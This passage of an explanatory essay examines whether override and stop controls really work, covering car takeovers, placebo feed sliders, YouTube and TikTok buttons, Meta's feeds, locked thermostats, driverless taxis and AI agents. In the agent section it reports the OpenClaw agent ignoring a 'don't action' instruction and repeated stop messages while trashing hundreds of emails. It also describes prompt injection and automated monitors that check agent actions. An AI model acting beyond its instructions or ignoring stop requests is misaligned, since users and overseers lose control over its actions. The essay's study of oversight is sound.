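A designer has to measure the left side of the inequality with users who don't know what is coming. In a takeover experiment, only the first trial is a surprise. The Lion Air captain took 11 seconds to trim back the first time and usually three to six after that, although he still didn't know what was causing the movement. The designer can preserve the surprise by telling participants that the study concerns comfort or navigation, letting the system work perfectly for half an hour or longer, and then introducing one fault. This requires many participants, because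 each provides only one useful result. A test that averages ten takeovers per person needs fewer participants, but each person has already practised before nine of the ten.

A test of whether users can override in time should start the fault where a real one would start. Boeing's test moved the stabiliser directly, which left out other effects of a sensor failure. A false reading from the angle-of-attack sensor would also have set off the stick shaker and made the instruments disagree. In a car, a tester could cover a camera so that every system that depends on it produces its own warning, rather than trigger only the takeover request. The test should measure whether users do the most urgent thing first, because someone can respond quickly by silencing an alarm without overriding anything.

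Test participants should include people who have never read the manual. Pilots are among the best-trained users of any automated system, yet EAIB lists the Ethiopian captain's training on the differences between the older 737 and the MAX as a computer-based course. A car's driver may have borrowed it that morning. Tests should also include people with less strength, slower reactions or poorer hearing. US aircraft rules offer a model for strength because they limit the force a pilot must apply in handling tests. For pitch, the limits are 75 pounds with two hands for a short time and 10 pounds for a prolonged time, far below what the Ethiopian crew had to hold.

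An average response time can hide the users who respond too late. Suppose drivers test two warning designs, and the dry-road deadline is 7.7 seconds. With the first, every driver responds in 4 seconds. With the second, 95% respond in 2.5 seconds and 5% in 12.5, so the average is better, at 3 seconds, but one driver in twenty crashes. Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so the average excludes them and makes the design look faster than it is. Studies should report the share of all participants who had not acted effectively by the deadline.

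Small tests provide little information about the share of users who respond too late. If that share is p, the chance that a test with n people includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n. So even if all 100 participants in a trial respond in time, 3% of users could still be too late, which would mean 3,000 failures in every 100,000 takeover requests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one user in 1,000 is late, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 people, each given one unexpected takeover request, and no failures. Few manufacturers will run a trial of that size before launch, so the car also needs a safe response for when the user does nothing, and that response needs its own tests.

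## Testing whether a control changes what the machine does

Reaching a stop button in time doesn't help a user if pressing it has no effect. To find out whether a control works, a tester compares what happens when people use it with what happens when they don't, keeping everything else as equal as possible. The tester then measures again later to see whether any change lasted.

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 videos that a service recommends are of a kind the user has said she doesn't want. Among similar users with a working "not interested" button, the figure is 35. The share that the button removed is

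(40 − 35) / 40 = 12.5%.

The company can truthfully claim that its button reduces unwanted recommendations, although users still get seven out of eight of them.

Comparing the same users before and after they press the button is easier but less reliable. If the topic was going out of fashion, unwanted recommendations might have dropped from 40 to 36 without the button. The button would then have removed only one of those 36, or less than 3%. A better method is to disconnect the button for a random group of users without telling them. They press it in the same situations as everyone else, so any difference in what the two groups see afterwards comes from the button.

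Detecting small effects also takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40 to 35 unwanted videos per 1,000 recommendations at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 23,000 recommendations in each group, and more if many of them come from the same few people. One user who presses a button and watches her feed for an evening can't tell whether the button removed an eighth of the unwanted videos or none.

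### Controls that only reassure

Asking users whether they feel in control is a poor substitute for testing the control itself, though it is easier. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues ran an interview study and an online study with an experimental version of a Twitter feed. Some participants had a "popularity" slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that shuffled them at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

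A control that has no real effect but makes users feel better is called a placebo. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues including Vaccaro (2025) put the benefit of the 2018 placebo slider at about one point on a seven-point satisfaction scale. In their own experiment, they found a much smaller benefit. They gave 762 Americans a minute to browse a feed with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the top two threads, or no control at all. Some of those without a control saw posts in random order, to check whether people simply liked the variety.

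The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale, and the true difference could easily be zero. Only about 30% of the people with a slider used it. Those who did were slightly more satisfied, apparently because they expected it to help. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found similarly small effects. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the earlier slider may have been useful because the 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider, even a random one, brought up new posts, while participants in the later study could keep scrolling.

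Smithsonian Magazine describes placebo controls such as pedestrian-crossing buttons that New York deactivated long ago, and office thermostats whose main function is to stop people from complaining to the landlord. Such controls may provide less comfort than some people assume when they defend placebo buttons as harmless and a way to make waiting easier. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted, unless it really made that more likely.

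Even if a placebo control reliably comforted people, it would stop them from looking for something that works. Someone who believes she has turned off videos about dieting may not ask a friend for help or delete the app. A pedestrian loses almost nothing by pressing a dead button, since the light will change anyway, but a passenger who relies on a dead emergency button may lose her chance to get out.

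Hsu and colleagues think placebo controls in social media are rarely ethical, but they imagine exceptions. A platform might ignore a request for more exercise videos from a user with an eating disorder because it believes she would approve if she were thinking about her health. The platform would need more than its own guess about her wishes to justify this. If she asked for this protection in advance, the platform is keeping an agreement with her. If she didn't, it could openly refuse and explain why, which would protect her from the videos without deceiving her.

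In ordinary use, people can also be satisfied with settings that don't give them control. In *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) found that settings made people more satisfied whether or not they worked, yet people described improvising to get the feed they wanted instead of using the settings.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a large test of whether YouTube's buttons stop unwanted recommendations. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 people took part between December 2021 and June 2022 by installing a browser extension. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. It worked as follows:

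1. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group.
2. When someone in one of four groups pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history".
3. When someone in the control group pressed it, the extension sent nothing.
4. The extension recorded what YouTube recommended afterwards.
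5. Research assistants compared 44,434 pairs of videos, each consisting of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and judged whether the two were too similar. A machine-learning model estimated similarity for the rest of the 163 million pairs.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the rate of bad recommendations in the control group at about 2.3%, or 23 per 1,000. Fortune's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want* (2022) gives the share of these recommendations that each signal prevented. To illustrate, the last column of the table applies those shares to the 23 per 1,000.

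| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Left out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | About 13 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | About 16 |
| Dislike | 12% | About 20 |
| Not interested | 11% | About 20 |

All four signals had some effect, but a user who presses "Not interested" probably expects more than an 11% reduction in bad recommendations. The buttons worked better on the homepage than in the sidebar beside a playing video. The rate of bad recommendations also fell over time, even in the control group, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the buttons' effect.

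YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard in a statement quoted by 9to5Google. It said that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, and that the report ignored how YouTube's systems work. It is reasonable to object to counting every similar video as a failure. Someone who rejects one horror compilation may still want others, and Mozilla itself acknowledged that one rejection needn't suppress a whole topic permanently. Participants may also have kept watching videos like the ones they rejected.

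The objection is weaker for "Don't recommend channel", because its label describes a specific effect. In the control group, 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. Pressing the button reduced this to 0.1%, so about a quarter of those recommendations still appeared. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some participants had gone back to the channel themselves, for example through a search, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

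### Why a later audit found a much stronger effect

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same buttons in August 2022 and got a very different result. They used automated accounts instead of volunteers. They had each account watch 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then used a single method 40 times to try to get rid of that topic. Clicking "Not interested" on recommended videos removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average. "Don't recommend channel", the most effective button in Mozilla's study, removed 49%.

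The two studies tested different uses of the button. The automated accounts clicked "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage, up to 40 times, and watched nothing more about it. Mozilla's participants watched whatever they liked, and those who rejected any videos rejected about five each. The button can therefore be effective for someone who uses it persistently but have little effect for someone who uses it occasionally. Liu and colleagues also had little data for each comparison. They used five accounts for each method on each topic, with ten homepage recommendations per account, so a drop from 18% to zero is a difference of nine videos.

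None of the methods significantly reduced how often the topic appeared in the recommendations beside a playing video. A user who had cleared the topic from her homepage could still see it recommended when she opened a video.

In a survey for the same study, about 44% of American adults who use YouTube didn't know about the "Not interested" button. Among those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use controls like these. Design partly explains the low use. When the analysis left out the heaviest users, participants who could see Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback more than twice as often as those who had only YouTube's own menus.

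These results describe YouTube in 2022, and the company has changed the service since. In 2023, for example, it stopped recommending videos on the homepage to people who had turned off their watch history and had little earlier history. This control is blunter but much clearer, because users can see whether the page is empty. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that findings from this kind of audit are hard to reproduce and don't stay valid for long. Anyone using a 2022 figure to judge a button today should repeat the test.

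### Whether the effect lasts

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, built the later measurement into their study of TikTok's For You page, a feed that responds to both what users watch and the preferences they state. They trained an account to show interest in a topic, then copied its viewing history to several new accounts, so that the copies started out the same and differed only in their later activity.

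In one test on TikTok, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The button reduced cooking videos by 84.4% compared with watching, but a user who dislikes them would skip them anyway. Compared with skipping, the reduction was about 70%, which is still large, and the remaining share was close to what an account with no interest in cooking would see. TikTok hides the button in the share menu or behind a long press, so people may not find it.

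The researchers then had some accounts stop rejecting the topic and start watching it again. In all five runs on cooking, accounts that had skipped the videos soon saw significantly more of them than accounts that kept skipping. The same happened in four of five runs on fitness and two of five on sports betting. It happened less often with accounts that had used the button, but it still happened with some.

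Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted. Someone who has started to enjoy cooking videos again would be glad to see more of them. Someone trying to stop gambling may watch one betting video in a weak moment, and a feed that responds by showing her more undoes her earlier decision. The button doesn't let users say which case applies to them. The experiment didn't test how long the effect lasts for a user who stops pressing the button but doesn't start watching the topic again.

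### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A court in the Netherlands has ruled on a control that worked only temporarily. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Both apps opened with a feed that Meta arranged using a profile of the user's interests and behaviour. Users could switch to a feed without profiling, but the profiled one returned when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. Bits of Freedom also complained that the alternative was hard to find, and that Instagram users who chose it lost direct access to features such as messages.

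The case depended on three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act, the law that sets duties for online platforms:

- Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't use profiling.
- Article 27(3) requires a platform with several options to let users select and change their preferred one at any time. The control must be easy to reach from the place where the recommendations appear.
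- Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

None of these articles explicitly requires a platform to remember the user's choice. But on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court held that a choice that keeps resetting defeats the law's aim of giving users real control. It also held that Meta's design was a prohibited dark pattern, meaning an interface that steers people away from what they want. The court rejected the view that it was enough for people to be able to choose the other feed every time they opened the app.

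The court gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to reach for users in the Netherlands and to preserve their choice, including after the app restarts. Meta would have to pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. Bits of Freedom had used a fast-track procedure because a parliamentary election was due on 29 October. Rulings in that procedure are provisional, so the judgment is an early reading of the Act and not settled law. Meta said it would appeal, arguing that the European Commission, not national courts, should deal with such questions.

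Resetting a control is sometimes justified. Speed assistance in a European car comes back on at every start to protect pedestrians, who have no say in the driver's choice. When a feed returns to profiling its user, the reset protects nobody in a comparable way, and it benefits the company that sells advertising on the feed.

Testing whether a setting persists requires no statistics. The tester selects the setting, closes and reopens the app, and checks whether the setting is still selected, then repeats this after a week and after an update.

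### Thermostats in Colorado

Some overrides work on ordinary days but stop working when people most want them. On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado above 90°F, about 22,000 households couldn't turn down their smart thermostats for several hours. They had joined AC Rewards, a scheme that let the utility Xcel Energy raise their temperature settings a few degrees when demand for electricity was high. In return, they received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year. One customer told a Denver television station that his thermostat was stuck in the high 70s. Others posted that their homes had reached 88°F.

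Members could normally override these adjustments, but the terms made an exception for emergencies. Xcel said it had locked the controls for the first time in the scheme's six years because an unexpected outage at a plant in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy air conditioning use. It also pointed out that the scheme was voluntary.

Xcel's reasons are better than they may have seemed to someone in a hot living room. A power shortage can cause blackouts for people who never joined the scheme, including some who depend on medical equipment. Protecting these people can justify a hard limit on members' thermostats.

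It is harder to establish how much the lock itself contributed. Evaluations of American schemes commonly report that households override roughly a tenth to a third of thermostats during an event, and more on hotter days and during longer events. If each of the 22,000 thermostats saves 1 kilowatt and 20% of households would override, the scheme saves 22 megawatts with the lock and 17.6 without it. The lock then adds 4.4 megawatts on a system whose summer peak is several thousand megawatts. Grid operators do combine many small savings in an emergency, and more people than usual might have overridden on such a hot day. But the utility could have kept most of the benefit while letting a household with a newborn or someone ill override, perhaps if it gave up that year's credit.

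The exception in the terms gave members legal notice, but few people reread the terms of a thermostat discount. Someone who had used the dial during ten earlier events would have concluded that it always worked. A tester who checked it on a mild afternoon would have made the same mistake. Designers therefore need to test an override under the conditions in which people will most want it, and to tell users in advance, on the device, when it won't be available.

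### Stop buttons in driverless taxis

A rider in a driverless taxi usually has no steering wheel or brake she is allowed to use. Waymo, which runs the largest American service, gives her a "Pull over" button in its app and on a screen in the car. The company says the car then looks for a safe place to stop, which may not be where she is. Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, also lets riders contact support staff and ask to end a trip early. In both cases, the car's software determines where and when to carry out the rider's request.

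This is sensible because a car that stopped immediately whenever a passenger pressed a button could halt in a tunnel or on a level crossing, which would also endanger the drivers behind. But the rider has less control than the word "stop" suggests. At 65 mph, a car that takes two minutes to reach an exit travels about 3.5 kilometres after she presses the button.

The arrangement is weakest when the software is at fault. In December 2024, Mike Johns was going to the airport in Arizona when his Waymo began driving in circles around a car park. He filmed himself telling a support agent that he couldn't get out, while the car made about eight loops. The agent asked him to open his app and said she couldn't control the car. Waymo later said that the problem had delayed him by just over five minutes and that a software update had fixed it.

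The video is evidence that calling support didn't stop the car promptly. It doesn't establish that the pull-over button failed, since it mainly records the phone call. But a pull-over request goes to the same driving software that was sending the car in circles, so a fault in that software could also disable the button. Waymo's human staff don't provide a fully separate way to stop the car. The company says they supply information the software requests, such as which lane is open, while the software stays in control of the driving. The same problem arises when an AI agent keeps running after its user tells it to stop.

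Even a perfectly reliable stop button is useless to a rider who needs the car to move. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and harassed the woman inside. The car, as designed, did not drive into them, but this left her unable to get away. A human driver might have reversed or found a way around them.

To test a pull-over button, an operator should measure the time and distance from the press to a complete stop on many kinds of road, and publish the slow cases along with the average. On a closed track, the operator should also create a routing fault like the one in Arizona and have riders press the button while the car is looping. If the car keeps going, it needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on its route planner. That system would still have to avoid stopping where other traffic is likely to hit the car.

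### Signs that an override is only apparent

Any of these signs is worth investigating, but a control can show one for a good reason, as the speed assistance and the taxi's delayed stop do.

| Sign | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is the same with or without the control | Disconnect it for a random group and compare | The placebo popularity slider |
| Many people don't know it exists | Ask users before showing it to them | YouTube's "Not interested" button |
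| It takes dozens of uses to have much effect | Count the presses needed for a given reduction | The 40 attempts by automated YouTube accounts |
| It works in one part of the system only | Measure everywhere the machine acts | YouTube's homepage and the list beside a video |
| The old setting comes back by itself | Close the app, reopen it, and check again a week later | Meta's feeds before the Dutch ruling |
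| Ordinary use cancels it | Go back to normal behaviour and measure again | Topics returning on TikTok |
| Using it takes away something unrelated | List what stops working | Direct access to messages, in the complaint against Meta |
| It is unavailable in an emergency | Read the exceptions and test on a peak day | Xcel's locked thermostats |
| The machine decides when to obey | Time the response, including during a fault | The pull-over button in a driverless taxi |

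## Approving and stopping AI agents that act for their user

A passenger's request to stop a driverless taxi goes to the software driving the car. AI agents often have the same weakness, because the obvious way to stop one is to type a message to the model doing the work.

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a user asks one to book a weekend trip:

1. The model reads the request and may write a plan for the user to approve.
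2. It chooses an action, such as searching for flights, and writes a tool call, which is a structured request to another program.
3. The software around the model carries out the call and returns the result.
4. The model reads the result and chooses the next action. The loop continues until the task is finished, the agent needs something from the user, or somebody stops it.

Before the agent starts, the user can correct its plan or limit which accounts it can reach. While it runs, she can answer approval prompts, interrupt it, or take over the screen. OpenAI's Operator, for example, lets users take control of the browser, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Afterwards, she may be able to undo what the agent did. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previews, confirmations and ways to interrupt, and says agents should prefer reversible actions, such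 as saving a draft instead of sending an email.

A user can have these controls and still not know when to use them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent systems and found that most ran a whole task without asking for confirmation. Some paused, but only when they couldn't continue, for instance because they lacked a password. A user who wanted to catch a mistake as it happened had to keep watching. Six of the eight people in their preliminary study said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control.

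### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an AI agent that was sorting her email. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that users connect to their own accounts, and she ran it on a Mac mini.

OpenClaw had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Instead, it started moving emails to the trash and the archive in bulk. According to software blogger Simon Willison's description of the screenshots she posted, at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept issuing commands, including one with a note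 to keep looping until it had cleared everything old.

When an OpenClaw agent began deleting a Meta AI safety researcher's emails, she tried to stop it remotely. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. She ran to her Mac mini and killed every process on it, but by then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

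Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which holds the conversation and everything the agent has read. When the window fills up, the software compacts it by replacing older material with a shorter version. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that her instruction was part of the chat, so compaction could remove it, which Yue says is what happened.

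This account comes from her. Her screenshots support the sequence of messages but don't establish the cause. CoClaw, a website that examined the public record, notes that the product material it reviewed doesn't independently confirm that compaction lost the instruction. The agent later told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but she had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the agent could have given that answer whether or not the instruction was in its context window during the deletions.

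Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. Her test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so her tests couldn't have revealed this fault. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told her that OpenClaw's code responds to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, her messages may have failed because they included other words, since none of the four that Willison describes was just "stop". A stop command that depends on exact wording is of little use to people who don't know the wording, and Yue apparently didn't know it even though she specializes in AI safety.

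### An instruction and an enforced stop

An instruction is text that works only if the model has it and acts on it. An enforced stop is a feature of the software around the model, and it blocks the next tool call whatever the model writes. Yue's "don't action" and her messages from the phone were instructions, whereas killing the processes was an enforced stop, and it worked.

After the incident, the agent wrote her rule into a memory file. Tom's Hardware explains that such a file effectively survives compaction, which makes the rule harder to lose. But the model can still disregard the rule, because the file is only text for it to read.

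| Where the user's rule is | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| In the chat | Compaction removes it, or the model disregards it |
| In a file that the agent rereads | The model disregards it |
| In a separate program that uses a model to judge each action | The second model misjudges the action |
| In a separate program with fixed rules | The rule doesn't cover the action, or the user has switched it off |
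| In the permissions of the email account | The user granted more access than the task needed |

Malicious text can also defeat the first two. An attacker can put instructions in an email, and an agent that reads the email may follow them. This attack is called prompt injection.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites Yue's case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The user sets a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, such as spending or deleting, and the program applies the rules before passing a call to a tool. It uses a language model to identify each tool's consequences, which the model sometimes gets wrong. In a simulated test of "never" rules, the program let through 14% of the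 tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Asking the user about doubtful cases reduced the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised the share wrongly blocked to 7%.

Read-only access, the last row of the table, would probably have been the simplest protection for Yue. An agent only needs to read emails to suggest which ones to delete. Even if Yue's agent had lost her instruction, it could not have deleted anything. After seeing the suggestions, she would have had to delete the emails herself or grant the agent more access.

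### Approval habits

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. The company sells the agent and wants people to let it work for longer, so it has an interest in how readers interpret the figures. Most of the users are software developers, who may understand an approval prompt better than other people.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology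 news site, considers the rise in interruptions small and says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users stopped. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

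Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That may well be right, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because most prompts concern harmless actions that a careful user would approve too.

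A user who approves 95% of prompts regardless of their content will let through 19 out of 20 harmful actions. A company has to plant harmful requests among the prompts to find out whether its users approve by habit.

In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and people protecting their own files might do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

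Many users respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show users what the action would do. For example, one agent asked for permission to run an ordinary-looking setup script, but approval let the script run any code it contained. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often automatic approval goes well.

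### What ordinary users approve

Yan's experiment is more relevant to people who use an agent for travel and email. In it, 113 Americans who didn't work in software each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action. For the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance for four kinds of action.

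| | Approve every action | Model filters first | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who were asked to approve each action allowed 94% of the required actions, but also 40% of the extra ones. Setting rules in advance seemed to give users more control but blocked fewer extra actions, mainly because 114 of the 140 rules told the agent to ask first, and users then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. They could have blocked all access to private data without losing anything the tasks required, but only 10 of 35 people did. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

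These approvals weren't all mistakes. In the group that saw every prompt, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Yan counted both as overreach because they went beyond the assigned task. Participants had nothing real at stake, and some joined the third group without random assignment, although the result was similar when Yan left them out.

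The second group's results also show that reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more selective. The model passed all seven extra actions to the user and removed eight prompts about required actions. Users still approved 46% of the extra actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who saw every prompt. But with only 18 actions, the first group may not have had time to tire of prompts.

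### Prompts that show the consequence

An approval prompt may not show the user enough to catch a forbidden action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note then leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

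In a test of four kinds of prompt, 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind, made 960 decisions in all. Half the requests violated the user's instructions.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Adds the exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Adds the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
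| Same facts, organised to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

The last prompt stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It left the user to decide whether that broke the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it added about 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Both detailed prompts were also much more tiring than the short one, and neither worked especially well when the harm depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 out of 30 harmful requests with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they didn't register it in advance. A person who meets a harmful request every other time is also likely to be more suspicious than someone who meets one a month.

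### What fewer, better prompts could change

The share of harmful actions that a user stops is s × c, where s is the share that trigger a prompt and c is the share of those prompts the user refuses. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful. If the agent asks about every action and the user refuses 5% of prompts by habit, she stops an average of 0.5 of the 10 harmful actions. If the agent instead asks about only 50 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, s falls from 1 to 0.8, and she stops more harmful actions on average only if c rises above 6.25%.

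| Prompts | s | c | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions, approved by habit | 100% | 5% | 0.5 of 10 |
| 50 actions, with the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers early in a session | 80% | 17% | 1.4 of 10 |
| 50 actions, with the refusal rate for Hossain's short prompt | 80% | 45% | 3.6 of 10 |
| 50 actions, with the refusal rate for Hossain's consequence prompt | 80% | 76% | 6.1 of 10 |

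Asking less often is worthwhile here if it raises the refusal rate for harmful actions above 6.25%, since 0.8 × 6.25% equals the original 5%. Fewer prompts also give the user time to read each one. At the median times in Hossain's study, 1,000 short prompts would take four and a half hours, while 50 consequence prompts would take 28 minutes.

The last row is probably optimistic, because it assumes that users at home would be as suspicious as the volunteers. Even so, four of the ten harmful actions get through, two of them without a prompt. The user needs some other protection against those.

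### Checking plans and half-finished work

A user who reviews a plan decides on many actions at once, and people seem to read plans more critically than prompts. It is less clear whether they improve the plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a simulated agent on six everyday tasks. Some could edit its plan, some could correct each step as it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows how often the agent did the task correctly.

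| Task | No involvement | Edit the plan | Correct the steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set and change an alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them unless the user split the step. The alarm plan was already correct, but some users introduced errors by editing it. The trip plan was also fine, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary, which users could correct only while the agent was running. Involvement also increased users' mental workload without making them better at judging when to trust the agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so we can infer little about current agents from its success rates. But users can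 still make a good plan worse by editing it, and this risk will apply to more plans as agents improve.

Zhou and colleagues studied when a user should check a task that is under way. They noticed that people confirm whether the result is right, search for the first error, correct it, and have the agent redo everything after it. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 of 10 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. If she checks after step 5, it redoes four. Checking after every step would save the most rework but would take too much of her time. They use a model to choose the checkpoints that minimise the expected total of checking and rework.

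In an experiment with 48 people, checking the agent's work at points during a task, rather than only at the end, reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The method works well for a spreadsheet, where the agent can redo a bad step. But if step 2 sends an email to the wrong person, a check after step 5 is too late to stop it.

### The case for fewer interruptions

Some evidence suggests that a second AI model is a better first check on an agent's actions than the user. Claude Code's "auto mode" sends each action to a model that blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When Anthropic gave this model the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. People caught only 6 that the model had let through, so adding their judgment to the automated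 check would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

An automated check also isn't subject to fatigue, and it may keep people from switching off protection. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. For those users, the realistic alternative to an automated check may be no check at all. Frequent prompts also remove much of the reason for having an agent. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

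In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. The evidence for the change comes mainly from Anthropic. In its announcement, it reports that among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The announcement also doesn't include how often the check blocks harmless actions, which is the main drawback for the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

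A safety check also can't detect all of a user's preferences. It can detect a command that wipes a disk, but a traveller has to decide for herself whether she wants $12 insurance. Interrupting the user less often is easiest to justify for routine actions she could reverse, and hardest for choices that depend on her preferences or expose someone else's data.

### Design choices and their costs

No single control covers every case, as Yue's inbox and two of the extra actions from Yan's experiment illustrate.

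| Control | Trashing hundreds of emails | Buying a $25 lounge pass | Reading bank transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only before irreversible actions | No prompt, if the trash counts as reversible | Prompt | No prompt, if reading counts as reversible |
| Spending cap of $50 a day | No effect | Allows it | No effect |
| Five-minute delay with a cancel button | Helps if the user sees it | Helps if the user sees it | Helps, but slows the task |
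| Undo | Restores emails still in the trash | Works only with a refund | Can't undo it |
| Enforced stop on the phone | Saves the remaining emails | Too late after payment | Too late after reading |

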